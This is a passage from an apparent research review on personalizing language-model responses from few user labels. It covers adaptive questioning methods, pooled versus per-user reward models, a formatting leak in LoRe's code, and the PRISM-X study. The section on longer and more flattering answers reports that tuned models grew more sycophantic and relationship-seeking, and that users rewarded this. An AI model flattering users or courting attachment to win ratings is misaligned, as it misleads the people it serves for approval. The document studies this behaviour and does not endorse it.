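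CAPE first fits a regression to other users' complete profiles to learn how ratings of some criteria predict ratings of the rest. After each answer from a new user, it applies Bayes' rule to update its estimates of the user's ratings on all the criteria, including those it hasn't asked about. It then asks about either the criterion whose rating should be most informative about the whole profile or the one with the most uncertain estimate, depending on which rule worked better in validation. After five answers, it predicts the full profile and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

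In one example, two users want to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both about a conversational tone. One rates it 5 and next gets a question about humour, while the other rates it 1 and gets a question about formal definitions. After five questions, CAPE has found all three of each user's real preferences.

Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with an 8B language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. All the users were simulated, and each cared about only two to four criteria on average. A response scored 0% if it suited the user no better than one written without any preference information, and 100% if it suited the user as well as one written from their true profile.

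| Problems | Average profile, no questions | Reinforcement learning, 5 questions | CAPE, 5 questions | Questions needed by reinforcement learning for each CAPE question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2% | 71.4% | 77.4% | 7 |
| Mathematics | 74.3% | 76.2% | 80.1% | 2.5 |
| Social reasoning | 82.1% | 71.3% | 87.3% | More than 15 |
| Common sense | 72.4% | 55.2% | 78.2% | More than 15 |

CAPE averages 80.8%, against 68.5% for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning model received a reward only for the final response, so it had to learn from that sparse signal both which preferences go together and which questions to ask. On the mathematics problems, it asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

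Most of CAPE's lead over reinforcement learning, however, comes from writing for the average user, which scores 75.5% without asking any questions, seven points above reinforcement learning. CAPE's five questions add about five more points. On social reasoning and common sense, the average profile beats reinforcement learning by more than ten points, so the ratio of "more than 15" mainly reflects reinforcement learning's weak performance. Choosing questions adaptively helps less than learning the connections between preferences. Five chosen questions do slightly better than six random ones, so adaptive choice reduces the number needed by about one per user.

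CAPE starts again with each new task instead of building a lasting profile, because the same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology. Five questions are reasonable before a long piece of work, but few people would answer them before every short request.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses similar reasoning to build a profile that a system can keep. It asks survey questions about a person's values and estimates 32 numbers that describe the person. It picks the question whose answer should best predict that person's answers to other questions. It stops when the predictive value of the best remaining question falls below a fixed fraction of the first question's, so people whose answers are easy to predict can finish sooner.

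Xu and colleagues tested this on answers that people in the United States and Britain had given to the World Values Survey. The method stopped after 6% of the questionnaire on average and kept 94% of the accuracy gain from a person's full set of answers, while standard adaptive testing kept at most 42%. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the method predicted answers to other survey questions, not choices between chatbot responses, and people's views on religion or immigration may reveal little about whether they prefer responses with bullet points.

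### Finding one good response

A user who wants one good response to one prompt, such as a request for a dinner idea, may not need a profile. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, a method for finding that response. A model generates 20 text responses or 40 images, and the user compares them two at a time. A simple knockout tournament would take 19 comparisons for text and 39 for images, while UserAlign is meant to take 5 to 10 for text and 10 to 20 for images.

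UserAlign represents each text response by 64 numbers and the user by 64 weights. The system only needs to find a response near the top of the pool, so it doesn't have to determine all 64 weights, which ten comparisons couldn't do. At each step, it takes the response that looks best under its current estimate and pairs it with the response that could beat it by the widest margin under any weights not yet ruled out. The user's choice rules out all the weights that predicted the opposite choice. The process can stop once no other response could beat the current favourite by more than a chosen margin.

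Eliminating weights outright is fast because it assumes every answer is correct. Pădurean and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic for a short session about a single request. But if a user chooses wrongly 10% of the time, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is 35%, and one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the user's true weights. A version that allowed for mistakes needed many more comparisons.

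The team tested UserAlign with 960 people recruited online, half of whom chose according to their own tastes while the rest played a persona. At the end, it checked whether participants preferred the selected response to the model's default. These are the results for people who followed their own tastes.

| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food suggestions | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
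| Food suggestions | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

Most of the benefit came from asking people to compare options at all, rather than from choosing which pairs to show them. A randomly selected food suggestion beat the default 44% of the time. After ten comparisons between random pairs, this rose to 77%, and with chosen pairs it rose to 86%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the advantage of chosen pairs is suggestive for food and too small to establish for images. The advantage was larger, at 6 to 11 points, among people playing a persona, perhaps because a short description gave them clearer preferences.

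UserAlign carries nothing over from one prompt to the next. Someone who used it for ten requests a day would make 50 to 100 comparisons daily, whereas PReF's 15 comparisons produce weights it can apply to later prompts. UserAlign makes more sense for a choice that matters a lot to the user, such as a logo or a wedding speech.

### Learning during ordinary use

A chatbot can also collect labels while it answers the user's real questions, by showing two answers and recording which one the user picks. A badly chosen comparison then leaves the user with two poor answers. For example, an informative pair for PReF might contain one very long answer and one very short one when the user wants something in between.

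Regret measures this cost. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, define it for each question as

(best − first answer shown) + (best − second answer shown),

where each term is the answer's value to the user and "best" is the highest value among the available answers. Suppose a worked example is worth 1.0 to a student, a step-by-step explanation 0.8 and a formal proof 0.3. Showing the explanation and the proof gives a regret of 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. Some regret is unavoidable because the system has to show two different styles. Even the best pair, the worked example and the explanation, has a regret of 0.2. The excess regret of the pair shown is therefore 0.7.

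The CODuel method chooses between six tutoring styles. Each student asks 24 questions, and CODuel estimates seven weights for that student: one for each style, and one for how closely the student's choices follow an automatic rating of which style suits the question. CODuel starts with no data. As students finish, it learns how the weights vary among them and uses this as a starting point for the next student, but only if that starting point would have improved its predictions for earlier students. Otherwise, it learns about each student separately.

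In three tests with 350 simulated students each, CODuel removed 44–48% of the excess regret that random pairs would have caused. A reference system that was given each student's best weights at the start removed 81–85%. Without data from earlier students, CODuel removed only 27–30%, so much of its success came from that data. Its method of choosing pairs contributed little. CODuel will show a worse pair now if the student's choice should lead to better answers later, but on the development data this was not significantly better than always showing the two answers that looked best.

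These totals include students who arrived before CODuel had learned much. Compared with learning about each student separately, CODuel reduced excess regret by about 15% in the first quarter of arrivals and by 27–31% in the last. A language model simulated all the students. On 204 comparisons, it agreed with two of the authors 74% and 73% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other, but the authors were also judging on behalf of fictional students. The experiment also doesn't show how long a student's profile would remain useful, because no student returned for a second session.

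### Skipping questions with predictable answers

A user's earlier choices may already imply the answer to a new question. In *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for such cases with a method called MPG-DPO, which scores responses on correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. An automatic evaluator supplies these scores, and the user still gives one overall label per pair.

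Each label shows a trade-off that the user accepts. Suppose a user chose an answer that was two points better on correctness and one point worse on clarity. In another pair, where correctness was equal, the user chose the answer that was one point clearer. MPG-DPO assumes that the user will also accept any combination of these trade-offs. One and a half times the first plus half the second gives a gain of three points in correctness for a loss of one in clarity, so the system doesn't need to ask about that trade-off. No combination gives a gain of only one point in correctness for a loss of one in clarity, so a question about that could reveal something new. The system discards responses that are clearly worse under the accepted trade-offs, then asks about the pair on which the remaining evidence conflicts most.

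*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) had already used comparisons to estimate how much a user values different qualities, because people find it hard to state their priorities as numbers. MPG-DPO also rules out comparisons whose outcome seems settled.

In the main experiments, a language model, Kimi-K3, simulated the user. With the same number of labels, MPG-DPO's win rates were 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points higher than those of ordinary DPO on newly generated responses, across three 7B models and three benchmarks. The gains were larger when a stronger evaluator from the same family as the simulated user supplied the five scores, possibly because it was more accurate or because it shared the simulated user's preferences. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many labels a real person would have to give. MPG-DPO also updates the language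 model itself, which usually takes far more labels than fitting a few user weights.

Other attempts to choose what to label for this kind of training have had little success. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested a common method that picks the prompts on which the model's answers vary most, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in estimated reward. On models of up to 7B parameters, it was no better than random selection at producing preferred answers, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some training runs with the weakest model from collapsing.

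Automatic judges supplied all the labels in that study, and the aim was to improve a model for everyone, so better-chosen questions could still reduce the number of labels an individual user must supply. Freshly generated answers already vary in many ways, and a model can learn something from almost any of them. But if a new user will answer only ten questions, the system can waste far fewer of them. Random questions are still easy to choose and often work well, so a developer should include them as a comparison when testing any method for choosing questions.

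## Do a person's own labels improve predictions of that person's choices?

Well-chosen questions are worth asking only if the answers help predict the person's later choices. The fair baseline is a pooled model trained on data from similar people, because it needs no data from the user. Personalized models often beat this baseline by a wide margin when the users are simulated, but with real people the gain is often two percentage points or less, and one careful study found none.

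### The room for personalization

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines "room for personalization", the most that personalization could add, as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy for a person and that person's own consistency. If the pooled model predicts 70% of someone's choices, and the person would make the same choice again 90% of the time, the room is 20 percentage points. There is no room if people choose at random, or if everyone agrees and a pooled model can therefore learn all of their preferences.

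Preference datasets rarely include a person's answers to the same question asked twice, so the upper limit on prediction accuracy is usually a guess. Dong and colleagues infer from survey research that people are probably no more than 90% consistent. Simulated users are 100% consistent by construction, so personalization has more room to improve predictions for them than for real people.

A repeat rate also understates what a perfect model could predict. Suppose someone picks their favourite of two answers 85% of the time. They make the same choice twice with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, but a model that always predicted their favourite would be right 85% of the time.

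Dong and colleagues compared three datasets. P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. For PersonalLLM, the team treated eight reward models as users. Only the third dataset, which consists of summaries of Reddit posts, records the choices of real people. The team used data from the five annotators who had supplied the most labels.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which anyone disagreed | Each user's agreement with the majority |
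|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6, simulated | 100% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8, simulated | 87% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5, real | 49% | 81–87% |

On the Reddit summaries, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 81 to 87% of the time for each annotator. If annotators are at most 90% consistent, individual labels can add only 3 to 9 points. The 81 to 87% figures are slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people flipping coins would each match the majority 69% of the time.

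The pooled model that the team trained on these summaries reached only 64%, so the room for personalization, by their definition, is about 26 points. A better pooled model could gain roughly 20 of those points without any individual labels. A large gap between a pooled model and human consistency therefore doesn't establish that a lack of personalization is the cause.

### Eight approaches on real and simulated users

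Dong and colleagues tested eight approaches, two of which do not personalize. The table gives accuracy with the largest training sets, which appear to contain 35,000 to 100,000 labels per user.

| Approach | PersonalLLM (simulated) | P-SOUPS (simulated) | Reddit summaries (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 51% | 65% |
| Pooled reward model | 74% | 49% | 64% |
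| User's ID number added to the prompt | 72% | 50% | 61% |
| Three similar past choices added to the prompt | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| VPL | 74% | 62% | 64% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 81% | 51% | 59% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 86% | 80% | 62% |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 88% | 86% | 68% |

For the simulated users, training a separate reward model for each user beat pooling everyone's labels by 12 points on PersonalLLM and by 31 on P-SOUPS. For the Reddit annotators, the separate models were 3 points worse than the pooled one with 1,000 labels per person, and still 2 points worse with tens of thousands. Li and colleagues' method, which learns a list of numbers for each user, beat pooling by 4 points on the Reddit data. This is the best evidence for personalization from real users, but it has no error bars, and no ordinary user would supply tens of thousands of labels.

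Two other papers found little benefit from dividing the training data by user or group. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), reward models trained separately for each user were worse than a pooled one at picking the best of several candidate product reviews. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, sorted 21 Reddit annotators into two groups and trained a model for each. These models were 53.2% and 52.7% accurate, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. The differences mean little because all three models were barely more accurate than guessing.

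Dong and colleagues also tested adaptation to new users, but only on PersonalLLM. Most of the eight approaches can't handle a new user without retraining, so the team added two simple alternatives. One uses the reward model of the most similar existing user, and the other trains the pooled model a little further on the new user's labels.

| Labels from the new user | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
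| Pooled model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Most similar user's model | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model with further training | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Group Preference Optimization (GPO) uses a small transformer to predict a user's choice in a new pair from numerical representations of that pair and the user's labelled pairs. Like VPL's encoder, it learns by predicting some of a person's labels from others, and it needs no further training for a new user. On PersonalLLM, GPO with 30 labels came within 2 points of the 85% that a separate reward model reached with a user's full data. But GPO did worse than pooling on the Reddit summaries and no better than chance on P-SOUPS, so its success with 30 labels may depend on PersonalLLM's unusually tidy users.

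Averages can also hide very poor predictions for a single user. One of the eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and the pooled model predicted 35% of this user's choices correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A separate reward model predicted 71%, and the method of Li and colleagues predicted 57%. GPO reached 81% for this user but fell below 50% for two others. If real populations include such users, even a small average gain could matter a great deal to a few people.

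Further training can also damage a reward model's general abilities. Dong and colleagues started with a model that scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning in RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer sound answers. They then trained it on each dataset and retested it.

| Training data | Safety, separate models | Safety, pooled model | Reasoning, separate models | Reasoning, pooled model |
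|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 88% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| P-SOUPS | 82% | 70% | 77% | 58% |
| Reddit summaries | 93% | 87% | 84% | 83% |

The team calls this loss a "personalization tax" and puts it at up to 20%. However, the pooled model lost more than the separate models in every case. The loss therefore seems to come from further training on labels unrelated to safety or reasoning, and contradictory labels appear to make it worse. A developer who personalizes still has to check for such losses, and would have many models to check if each user had a separate one.

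### Removing the personal part of a model

Comparing a personalized model with a pooled one can mislead if the two differ in other ways, such as how carefully the researchers tuned them. Eldagla and colleagues put both into a single model. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), scores responses with a weighted sum of base reward functions, as PReF does, but splits each user's weights into two parts:

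w_u = w̄ + δ_u

All users share the weights w̄, and δ_u is the amount by which user u's weights differ from them. Suppose the shared weights are 0.8 for brevity and 0.3 for humour. A user whose δ is −1.0 for brevity and 0.2 for humour has weights of −0.2 and 0.5, and so slightly prefers longer answers. Training fits the base functions and both sets of weights together, with a separate penalty on the size of each part. Setting every δ to zero turns the personalized model into a pooled one, and any loss of accuracy measures how much the personal part contributed.

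The main test used English-language data from 200 people in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 preference pairs each. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model on 60% of the conversation turns, tuned it on 20% and tested it on the rest. Removing the personal part lowered held-out accuracy by 0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about six of the 9,010 test pairs. The ± covers only variation between training runs, so a different 200 people might give a slightly different result.

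Training on the labels made RBD 3 percentage points more accurate than the reward model it started from, but all of that gain came from the shared weights.

Neither too strong a penalty nor too few labels explains why personal weights didn't improve predictions. The team tried nine penalty strengths, including no penalty, in case the penalty had shrunk the personal weights to zero, and found no benefit at any of them. Personal weights also didn't help the 141 users with at least 200 labeled pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

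The team learned the base functions and shared weights from 140 people, then treated the other 60 as new users and fitted only δ for each.

| Pairs from each new user | Shared weights only | With personal weights | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The loss of 0.0124 with five pairs is no larger than the variation between runs, so it isn't firm evidence that personal weights do harm. But they never helped, even with 50 pairs, which is more than most of the methods for new users require. The shared weights beat the original reward model by 2.9 points for these 60 people, even though none of their data was used to fit those weights.

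Eldagla and colleagues also predicted one person's choices using the weights of another person chosen at random. If the weights captured individual taste, this swap should lower accuracy. It made almost no difference on either Community Alignment or PRISM.

### What the planted preferences rule out

A method may find no preferences because none exist or because it can't detect them. To test for the second possibility, the team planted preferences in artificial data and checked whether RBD recovered them.

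In the first test, a language model wrote 20 answers to each of 60 prompts, and 60 artificial users judged them. Each user liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. Users disagreed about which answer was better on 37% of the distinct pairs. One set of weights for everybody predicted 52% of choices correctly, while each user's own weights predicted 91%. Replacing a user's weights with another user's lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points on average. RBD can therefore find individual tastes when they are strong, consistent and easy to express as a weighted sum.

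The second test used PRISM's real responses, which the reward model represents as lists of 4,096 numbers. The team removed any existing preference along one direction in this space and planted a new one that split users into two groups with opposite tastes. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy was 83%, compared with 54% without the planted preference, and RBD placed 99% of users in the right group. PRISM participants have about 15 test pairs each and somewhat more for training, so a shortage of labels can't explain RBD's failure to find an equally strong preference in their real choices.

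Real preferences could be much weaker than the planted ones. The smallest planted preference shifted each pair by half the typical distance between two responses. Two responses usually differ by only about 1/64 of that distance along a randomly chosen direction among 4,096, so the planted shift was about 32 times the ordinary variation. The planted preference was also simple, because every user belonged to one of two opposite groups. The test does not show that RBD would detect a mild liking for humour, a taste shared by one person in 50, or a preference that the 4,096 numbers don't represent.

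Eldagla and colleagues accept these limits. They conclude only that RBD found no reliable benefit from personal weights in these two datasets, not that people have no individual preferences.

### The formatting error in LoRe's code

RBD builds on LoRe, which also fits weights on shared base reward functions but doesn't allow negative weights. LoRe's published results were among the strongest for personalizing to real people from few labels. With about four examples from each new PRISM user, LoRe reached 71% accuracy, compared with 61% for a pooled model.

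When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's public code, they found that it prepared the two responses in each pair differently. It stored the preferred response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list in the programming language Python. The preferred response might therefore appear as

Try going to bed earlier.

and the rejected one as

['Avoid caffeine after noon.']

A model could pick the preferred response by avoiding square brackets, without learning anything about what people like. The test pairs had the same brackets, so held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem. The brackets also made the base functions useless for telling people apart, since they all ended up detecting the format.

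When both responses had the same format, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the original reward model's accuracy on PRISM without any training. Eldagla and colleagues also discarded 151 turns that had no rejected response and corrected a second mistake. LoRe can pull its base functions towards the direction that the original reward model uses for scoring, but the code had instead loaded an unrelated column of numbers from inside the network.

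Eldagla and colleagues report only a private response from the LoRe team, which attributed the gap between the published and corrected accuracies to the formatting problem. The published figure for PRISM was 71%, well short of 98%, so it isn't clear how the error affected the original experiments. A separate comparison by Cai and colleagues supports the lower estimate. LoRe correctly predicted 63.1% of new PRISM users' choices, about one percentage point less than a pooled model.

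The corrected version of LoRe also did poorly on Community Alignment, where it was 3.2 points less accurate than the original reward model when it used five or more base functions. It fitted 99.5% of its training labels but predicted only 61% of the test labels, which suggests that it had memorized individual choices. RBD fitted 72.5% of its training labels and predicted 67% of the test labels.

### Why some studies find a gain

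Despite the null result, other studies did find a benefit. Cai and colleagues compared seven methods on data from real people, repeating each experiment with 20 random splits of the users. The table shows accuracy for new users, who each supplied about three conversations on PRISM or 50 labels on the Reddit summaries.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
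| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, with tuning | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% |

On PRISM, most results are within a point of pooling, and two methods are clearly worse. More methods beat pooling on the Reddit data, where annotators gave more labels, but the gains are still small. Meta Reward Modeling, the team's own method, has the largest gain on both datasets. Its learned starting point may explain why it gains a little where RBD does not.

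Estimates of pooled accuracy on PRISM agree closely. In *PEBS* (2026), a pooled 7B reward model predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 participants whose labels it was not trained on, and RBD's shared weights reached 63.3%. If a personalized model scores far above these figures on the full dataset, as FSPO does, its data is also worth checking for formatting clues like those in LoRe's data.

The choice of model could explain some of the disagreement. RBD uses fixed representations from a reward model trained to give every answer a single score. Such a model may have discarded details that matter to only some people. P-GenRM instead reads the text of a user's past choices, and it beat pooling on both Chatbot Arena and PRISM.

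Those gains come from a benchmark that leaves out the easy pairs, which makes personal taste matter more. Suppose individual labels raise accuracy from 55% to 65% on contested pairs and change nothing on the rest. If one pair in ten is contested across a user's ordinary requests, the overall gain is one percentage point. A benchmark that keeps only contested pairs would show a gain of ten points.

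When candidate responses are similar, choices can also show little about personal taste, because they depend on small differences in quality that everyone would judge alike. This is a plausible explanation for the PRISM results. It is less convincing for Community Alignment, whose designers varied the values expressed in the opening responses, although responses in later turns may vary less.

The most important explanation could be that people's preferences change with the question. RBD gives each person one set of weights and uses it for every prompt. If someone wants short recipes but long explanations of a diagnosis, those preferences can cancel out in a single weight for length. The base functions can respond to the prompt, so RBD could in principle learn a separate function for preferring short recipes. But that would require enough people who differ on that specific preference, and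 200 users might not include enough of them.

People may also be inconsistent. Unless researchers repeat questions, they can't tell how much of the remaining error a perfect model could remove. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests that models can still improve, because language models imitating PRISM participants matched the participants' individual judgements far less well than the participants matched themselves.

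### When the user's criteria are known

Researchers can also look for individual preferences by stating them outright and checking whether a reward model can use them. Ma and colleagues built Personalized RewardBench from 2,830 questions, each asked by a different person and accompanied by a list of points that person wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that covered the points and one that avoided them. The benchmark counts the first as preferred.

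Without any information about the user, the best reward model chose correctly 72 to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Given the list of points, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 98 to 99% of the time. The gap of more than 20 percentage points is an estimate of how much personalization could improve accuracy under very favourable conditions. Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models fail to identify what individual users want.

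This result probably overstates the room for improvement in ordinary use. The answers in each pair were designed to differ on the points in the list, and the model that scored 98% had also written the answers, so it only had to recognize whether it had followed its own instructions. The users never chose between the two answers. The answers also differed slightly in general quality, with human annotators rating the preferred ones about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6.

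The team checked for the kind of clues that spoiled LoRe's results. A simple classifier using only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred answer 61 to 65% of the time. Style alone therefore helps identify it, but not enough to explain the 98% result.

Giving a reward model the user's ten most relevant past questions was much less useful than giving it the list of points. The past questions lowered the accuracy of ready-made reward models. After fine-tuning, they helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8B model but in only 5 of 15 with a 3B model. When a separate model first turned the past questions into a predicted list of points, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. The difficulty seems to be working out which parts of a person's history are relevant to the current question.

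*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used language models to extract facts and preferences from people's chat histories, then asked three annotators which of these should affect the answer to a new prompt. Each annotator marked about 20% as relevant, while the language models marked 40 to 60%. One untrained model marked "the user is creative" as relevant to a simple factual question. If four in five of a person's known traits are irrelevant to a given prompt, a method that applies all of them to every prompt will add a lot of noise.

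The team then gave five language models only the traits that most annotators had called relevant. The annotators still judged 54.6% of the personalized answers to be no better than generic ones. Language models acting as judges gave higher ratings than the annotators did, and several of them scored answers higher for mentioning a trait openly, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions made no difference to the annotators' ratings.

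Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict the annotators' ratings. The predictions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings, but this was close to the correlation of about 0.33 among the annotators' own ratings. As with the 51/49 split, we can't tell from one rating per person whether the annotators had different tastes or were unsure. They were also rating answers written for other people, so an answer that suited an unusual user perfectly could still have received a poor rating.

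## Do people prefer a model trained on their own labels?

A more direct test lets people judge a model that learned from their own labels. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries. In September 2025, almost two years after giving their ratings, each participant talked to their personalized model and three others without knowing which was which.

### The four models

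Three of the models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

- The generic model was Llama as Meta released it.
- The pooled model was Llama after DPO training on the labels of all PRISM participants.
- The personal model trained on the same labels, but also learned a separate set of numbers for each participant.
- The prompted model was an untuned Llama with a description of the participant in its prompt. Participants got either the 8B or a 70B version. The description contained either basic demographic details or a fuller profile, which GPT-4o had written from the participant's stated preferences, past conversations and choices.

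The instructions for all four models asked for answers of around 50 words.

The personal model used P-DPO, Li and colleagues' personalized version of DPO. It represents each user with ten soft tokens, which are lists of numbers placed before the prompt like extra words. In PRISM-X, each participant's soft tokens were a weighted mixture of ten sets that all participants shared, so only the weights, about ten numbers, were specific to each person.

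P-DPO computes the DPO penalty twice for every label, once with the participant's own soft tokens and once with generic tokens shared by everyone, then takes a weighted average. PRISM-X weighted the two penalties equally. If the model gives a participant's choice an 80% probability with their own tokens and 60% with the generic ones, the penalties are 0.22 and 0.51, and their average is 0.37. Training on the first penalty captures the participant's own taste, while training on the second produces the generic tokens that P-DPO uses for new users. When Li and colleagues dropped the second penalty, accuracy for new users fluctuated wildly during training.

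P-DPO works very well when tastes are simple and labels are plentiful. Li and colleagues took 23,299 comparisons of Reddit summaries from ten annotators and changed the labels so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. P-DPO predicted 91% of these annotators' held-out choices, compared with 59% for a pooled model. The labels from the three who preferred shorter summaries contained no evidence that a summary could be too short, and the tuned model produced empty summaries for them.

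### How the experiment worked

Each participant completed four rounds in random order. Three used PRISM's conversation types (open, values and controversy), and the fourth, about emotional wellbeing, was new.

In every round, participants wrote one opening prompt, saw a reply from each model and picked a favourite. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The instructions described a real purchase, which gave participants a reason to bid honestly, but the researchers told them at the end that no subscriptions were available.

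| Measure | Personal | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of favourite first replies | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Rating compared with the generic model | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Chance of ranking above the generic model | 59% | 58% | – | 43% |
| Weekly bid compared with the generic model | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

### A small gain from individual labels

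Training on PRISM labels clearly helped, but about three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from pooled training alone. Personalizing the model with each participant's own labels added another 1.46 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 2.8). Participants bid ten cents a week more for the personal model than for the pooled one, but that difference, like the difference in first-reply choices, narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants ranked the personal model above the pooled one about 51% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

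Even the 1.46-point gap may be an overestimate. In about 7% of conversations, participants saw an error message instead of a reply, most often with the pooled model. An error on the first turn lowered the rating by about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for these errors. Excluding the affected conversations instead reduces the gap to 0.9 points, excluding every round that contained an error reduces it to 0.7, and excluding every participant who saw an error reduces it to 0.4. The advantage of both tuned models over the generic one remains in all these checks.

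The experiment also lacks a comparison that would isolate individual taste. Besides using individual labels, the personal model differed from the pooled model in its soft tokens and two-part penalty, either of which could have improved it for everybody. Giving some participants the personal model with another person's soft tokens would have tested this. Eldagla and colleagues made a similar swap in Reward Basis Decomposition, and it barely changed their prediction accuracy.

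Participants were poor at judging which model had information about them. They rated the pooled model 5.5 points higher than the generic model on how likely it was to know their preferences, although neither had any information about them. The prompted model, which did, scored 3.9 points lower than the generic one. In 79% of rounds, the participant's favorite among the first replies was also the one they called most personalized. A developer who asks users whether a chatbot "feels personalized" may therefore mostly be measuring whether they like it.

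### Longer and more flattering answers

Part of the tuned models' advantage came from length. Their first replies averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. The odds that a participant would choose a reply rose 57% with every extra 100 characters.

After an adjustment for length, the prompted model was no longer significantly worse than the generic one in first-reply choices or rankings. The pooled model lost its advantage in first-reply choices, but the personal model kept a small one, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that individual tuning does more than lengthen the text. The evidence from the other measures is weaker. With the same kind of adjustment, the pooled and personal models were equally likely to rank first, and the gap between their ratings fell to about 0.7 points.

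The tuned models also behaved differently. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score the conversations from 1 to 10 on traits including sycophancy (flattery and undeserved agreement), relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool), and specificity (giving concrete advice that fits the user's situation).

| Trait | Increase in tuned models | Change in rating for each extra point |
|---|---|---|
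| Specificity | 0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | +1.11 |

If these associations were causal, the extra specificity would raise ratings by about 2.2 points, the extra sycophancy by 1.1 and the extra relationship-seeking by 0.7. They may not be causal, since people who enjoy a conversation may also draw friendlier replies from the model. In conversations with human participants, flattery from either side tended to be followed by more flattery from the other.

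A preference label records what someone liked during a short exchange, which may not be what serves them well over months. Pooled training already made the models more sycophantic. If a user often picks the reply that agrees with them, a method that fits their labels more closely could flatter them even more. PRISM-X took participants 52 minutes on average, so it could not measure long-term effects.

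### Do old preferences still apply?

In 2023, participants wrote a short description of how they wanted an AI model to behave. When they saw it again in 2025, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Just under half edited the text when invited to, usually only slightly. Of 20 themes in these descriptions, only the wish for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%. The descriptions remained this stable even though the share of participants using language models every day rose from 5% to 32%.

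Stable descriptions are only indirect evidence that old labels can be reused, because someone can want "honest and concise" answers for years while changing their mind about which answers are too short. Participants did not judge any of their old preference pairs again, so the study didn't measure how many of their original labels they would still give.

The team also asked participants to rate six sources of information for personalization by how useful each was, how comfortable they were with it, and how much control it would leave them. The table shows the average ratings.

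| Source of information | Acceptability out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Written instructions | 76 |
| Ratings of the model's answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | 36 |

People were much more comfortable with information they gave deliberately than with information a system would infer or collect in the background. Preference labels scored nearly as well as written instructions. However, the question did not specify how many ratings a person would have to give, and these participants had already agreed to two studies that involved rating answers.

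### Could simulated users have given the same answer?

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o received the participant's demographic details, stated preferences and description of their values. In one version, it read the participant's four conversations and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them.

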